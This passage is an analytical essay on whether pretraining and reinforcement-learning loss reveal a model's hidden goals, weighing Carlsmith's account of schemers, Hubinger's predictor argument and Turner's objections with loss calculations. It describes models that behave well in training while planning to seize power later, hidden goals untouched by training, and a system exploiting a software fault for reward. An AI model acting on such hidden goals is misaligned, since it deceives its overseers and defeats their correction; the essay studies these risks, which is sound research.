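Some properties that Hubinger and colleagues care about do not affect the pretraining loss. They want a predictor that makes each prediction as accurate as possible, without distorting early predictions to make later text easier to predict. During pretraining, the next token always comes from the corpus, whatever the model predicted. So a model that would steer the text if it could gets the same loss as one that would not, even with unlimited fresh text. Hubinger and colleagues write that if we knew only that a model had been trained on prediction,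 we could not safely use it for anything, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary. Their hope is that models will learn the prediction objective more easily than others because it is simple.

### Reasoning from the pressure of training

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers rewards as well as prediction. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He gave a probability of about 25% that training would produce a schemer if the model were goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than people, and if its developers had trained it on text and then with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks.

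A central reason for the estimate is that many goals could motivate scheming. A model with almost any long-term goal may have a reason to score well now, so that training does not change that goal. The goals that lead to high scores without such a plan are much more specific.

Carlsmith describes how training might turn an ordinary model into a schemer. When a model first understands that it is in training, it knows enough to pursue reward deliberately, but its goal probably does not lead it to earn as much reward as it could. Gradient descent makes whatever change raises reward most easily, and because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be close to the model's current goal. For example, a model that wants gold coins during the current task might become one that wants gold coins for all time, and so behaves as its developers want until it can get them.

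Carlsmith is unsure how strong this story is. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and each step has to raise the reward. A model halfway to becoming a schemer may not earn any more than before. The goal the developers intended may also be at least as close as a schemer's goal, since earlier training pushed the model towards it. And a schemer has to spend effort on planning, which could make it worse at its tasks.

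The optimum in this story is the highest reward the model could earn in training given its other abilities, rather than a floor on the text loss. It most closely resembles the model-size floor, because both concern the best a limited system can do. How close a model must come to this optimum depends on what Carlsmith, in *On “slack” in training*, calls slack. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm whose employees need to make money only sometimes. He guesses that pretraining has less slack than reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

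### Early stopping and badly defined limits

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his PhD on reinforcement learning, objected to this reasoning in the online discussion of Carlsmith's report. He wrote that people describe an algorithm in words, judge that it would have a lower loss than another, and conclude that gradient descent will select it. He thought the loss constrains training less tightly than that, and cited as evidence that developers stop training early to use their compute efficiently.

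Turner's other evidence was distillation, in which a small network is trained to match the probabilities of a larger one. The small network can reach a lower loss than a network of the same size trained on the data to convergence, so there were weights with a lower loss that ordinary training did not find. On this evidence, even training to convergence doesn't minimise the loss.

In another discussion, about reinforcement learning, Turner argued that people who reason from infinite data and training time must specify the mixture of data, whether data or training time goes to infinity first, and whether the system can interfere with its own training. For example, a system that can set its learning rate to zero does not have to converge.

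For language models, the order of the limits can change the answer. Suppose that every document in a corpus opens with a different sentence and ends with "tea" or "coffee" at random. A large enough network that makes unlimited passes over a fixed corpus can memorise which word ends each document, so its loss on that word in the training text approaches zero. This training does not penalise overconfidence on new documents, where the network might give one of the two words a probability of 99%. That prediction would be right half the time, for an average loss of 2.31 nats.

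If the network trains on unlimited fresh text, memorising documents doesn't lower its training loss, because it never sees the same document twice. The best it can do is give each of the two possible words a probability of 50%, which results in a loss of 0.69 nats on both text it has seen and text it hasn't.

A larger corpus does not by itself remove the difference. A network can memorise a corpus of any size, and keep its training loss near zero, if its size and the number of passes grow fast enough with the corpus. If the network stays the same size, it eventually cannot store all the text and has to learn the even odds. Regularisation discourages memorising, as the experiments on repeated text showed, but a developer who uses it is no longer minimising only the loss on the training text. Training on "infinite data" therefore approaches a perfect predictor only if the data is unlimited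 fresh text.

Hubinger's limit covers all the inputs from training and deployment, but the optimal answer to an ambiguous input also depends on how often each kind of source appears. Another critic made this point about Hubinger's definitions with the example of medical scans, where identical images can come from patients with and without cancer. In text, suppose an ambiguous sentence ends with "tea" 90% of the time in novels and 50% of the time in news reports. A perfect predictor that cannot tell the two apart gives "tea" a probability of 70% if both are equally common, and 86% if novels are nine times as common as news reports.

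For pretraining, the model-size floor and the entropy floor both meet Turner's demand, as long as the mixture of text is fixed and all the text is fresh. The remaining dispute is about how much can be inferred from these floors about a model whose training stopped before its loss reached them.

### Is the direction of pressure enough?

Hubinger replied to Turner that an argument about what training favours does not need to assume a perfectly trained model. In his view, training selects models by a combination of low loss and inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Although nobody knows the exact trade-off, he argued, we can assume that a future model performs at some high level and then ask which type of model reaches that level most easily. Turner argued that we do not know enough about how gradient descent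 selects models for this to work.

Christiano had given a similar reply to an earlier essay by Turner. He agreed that gradient descent does not find the best possible model and that its shortfalls could matter for safety, but he asked which particular failure would change the conclusion. He argued that one model having a lower loss than another is by itself a strong initial reason to expect gradient descent to move towards it. He also pointed out that if GPT-3 had started with statistical associations between words, an objection based on small, local steps might also seem to show that it could never have begun to use their meanings.

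Turner answered that a lower loss may explain why something should happen without explaining the chain of causes that produces it. He also thought the GPT-3 comparison was unfair to his essay, which was about reinforcement learning. A network trained to predict text gets feedback at every token on exactly which answer would have been better, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns only from the actions it happens to try.

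Which side is right about a particular behaviour depends largely on how often that behaviour affects the loss.

### What a rare habit costs

Suppose a model has a habit that raises its loss by 1 nat in a certain situation, meaning it gives the correct token only about 37% of the probability it would give without the habit. If the situation comes up once in every billion tokens, the habit raises the average loss by a billionth of a nat.

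Chinchilla's loss is about 0.157 nats above the entropy floor, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The table compares this gap with the loss from habits of different frequencies, each of which adds 1 nat when it matters.

| How often the habit matters | Effect on the average loss in nats | Times it comes up in 1.4 trillion tokens | Number of such habits that fit into the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
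| Once in 100 tokens | 0.01 | 14 billion | 16 |
| Once in 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 140 million | 1,600 |
| Once in a million tokens | 0.000001 | 1.4 million | 160,000 |
| Once in a billion tokens | 0.000000001 | 1,400 | 160 million |
| Never in training | 0 | 0 | No limit |

Christiano's reply is convincing for the most common habit. Removing that habit would improve Chinchilla as much as training it on about 670 billion more tokens, and training corrects it 14 billion times. Stopping training early is no reason to expect such a habit to remain, unless the network cannot represent anything better. We can therefore infer a lot from the loss about how a model handles grammar, common facts and everyday reasoning.

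Turner's objection is much stronger for the habit that matters once in a billion tokens. Removing that habit would lower the loss about as much as training on 51,000 more tokens of ordinary text. With batches of half a million tokens, the situation would appear in one batch out of 2,000, and each time the correction would compete with those from all the other tokens in the batch. Huang and colleagues' experiments showed that small models can lose what they learn from a rare example before the next one appears. A large model might still learn from 1,400 corrections, but its average loss would not show whether it had. A test on 10 million tokens of unseen text would have about a 1% chance of including the situation.

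More pretraining does not solve this problem. Even a model whose loss is within 1% of the entropy floor could have room for 18 million such habits. According to the refitted formula, reducing the whole gap to a billionth of a nat would take about 10^46 times Chinchilla's compute. The formula cannot be trusted anywhere near that far, but no plausible correction would make the required compute achievable.

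If a situation never appears in training, even a perfect loss on the training distribution is no evidence of how the model will behave in it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold objects. A model that wants coins and one that wants anything gold behave identically in that world, even if training selects strictly for the highest reward. Developers can distinguish them only by adding other gold objects to the training tasks.

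This weakens two opposite arguments about hidden goals. One is that training will produce a schemer because scheming slightly lowers the loss, and the other is that training would have removed a hidden goal because the goal raises the loss. Anyone making either argument has to show that the effect on the loss is large enough, and appears often enough, for gradient descent to follow it. A hidden goal that changes the model's behaviour only in situations that training does not include may not directly raise the loss at all.

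A hidden goal may still raise the loss indirectly, because the parameters that implement it could otherwise improve the model's predictions. According to the refit, each extra parameter in a model of Chinchilla's size lowers the loss by about 4 × 10^−13 nats. Suppose the goal and the planning that goes with it take up 7 million parameters, or one in ten thousand. This would raise the loss by about 0.000003 nats, nearly 3,000 times as much as the rare habit itself does. That supports Carlsmith's point that extra reasoning puts schemers at a disadvantage. But the increase is only about one part in 56,000 of Chinchilla's gap, and Carlsmith accepts that such effects could be too small to matter among the other influences on training.

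The calculation treats each habit separately, but a real network uses much of the same machinery for common and rare inputs, so what it learns from common text also affects what it does in rare situations. This is how networks can answer questions they have never seen. Their behaviour in rare situations is therefore far from random, but it depends on how they generalise, and the average loss contains little information about that.

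Turner's 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, makes a related criticism of arguments that count possible models. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who applied the argument for counting schemers to ordinary learning. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than generalise, so counting would predict that networks nearly always fail to generalise. That prediction is false, because networks can learn to add four-digit numbers. Turner concludes that the number of possible schemers is almost no evidence that training will produce one. He adds that this does not prove scheming impossible, and that he is not arguing that alignment is easy.

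Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments concerned other things, such as the number of weight settings that produce each type of model. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of weight settings well enough to do that count. If Turner is right, researchers can't tell what kind of model training builds from the loss or the number of possible solutions, so they have to study how the solutions develop.

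### Does longer training change the kind of solution?

The evidence suggests that training refines solutions found early but also produces new mechanisms, which sometimes replace old ones. The workings of an unfinished model may therefore not be a good guide to those of a converged one.

In 2024, Belrose and colleagues found that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. Early in training, a language model's predictions roughly match those based on the frequencies of single tokens, and soon afterwards those based on the frequencies of token pairs. Networks at this stage do well on artificial data that share only the simplest statistics of the real data. They later lose this ability as they come to depend on more complex patterns, so the early solution is not just a less precise version of the later one.

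A more dramatic change can happen when a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on half of a table of division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one run, the network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do equally well on the other half of the table. Anyone who had ended the run when the training score stopped improving would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

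Such long delays are less likely in pretraining, where a model sees most text about once. Still, Liu and colleagues showed in experiments with artificial text that a model's internal representations can keep changing in useful ways after its loss on unseen text has almost stopped falling. At that point, noticeably different networks can have the same loss.

Language models also learn different skills at different times. For instance, the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained was still getting better at using distant context late in training.

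These results make it risky to assume that a model has the same mechanisms when training stops as it would have if its loss reached its floor. Whatever the model has not yet learned most likely concerns rare facts, difficult problems and links between distant passages, since models learn common patterns early. None of the experiments looked for hidden goals, so they cannot show whether such goals would appear early, late or not at all.

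### Reinforcement learning has an optimum of its own

Most worries about scheming are about models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Training at that stage maximises reward instead of minimising loss on text, so it has a different optimum. How far a model's loss is above the entropy floor therefore doesn't show how close the model comes to the highest possible reward.

One common form of reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its pretrained probabilities. If p₀ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the optimal probability is proportional to

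p₀ × e^(r/β).

Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million after pretraining, and its reward exceeds every other answer's by 14β. At the optimum, its probability rises to about 55%. A behaviour too rare to matter for the pretraining loss can therefore become the model's usual behaviour. If the pretrained model was a perfect predictor, this change also raises its pretraining loss above the entropy floor while increasing its reward.

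Whether training reaches this optimum depends on which answers the model produces. If the rewarded answer has a probability of one in a million, the model would have to produce a million answers on average to find it once. Turner gives a more extreme example, in which a game-playing system could get a huge reward by carrying out 300 precise actions that trigger a software fault. Even if it chose each correct action half the time, it would succeed once in about 10^90 attempts. Training will not find this policy, even though it has the most reward, because the system never produces the experience it would need to learn it.

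Reinforcement learning data, unlike a pretraining corpus, depend on the model's own behaviour. A model that already avoids certain actions gets no feedback on them, so its existing behaviour can limit what it later learns.

Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model is still best understood as a predictor after training on human feedback. Turner limits the optimism in his memo to pretraining followed by light training of that kind. A reader asked him about much longer reinforcement learning, where a model reasons step by step at length and is rewarded for results on a wide range of tasks. He replied that this could be a very bad idea, because developers who train for agency may well get it, though he did not think disaster would follow by default.
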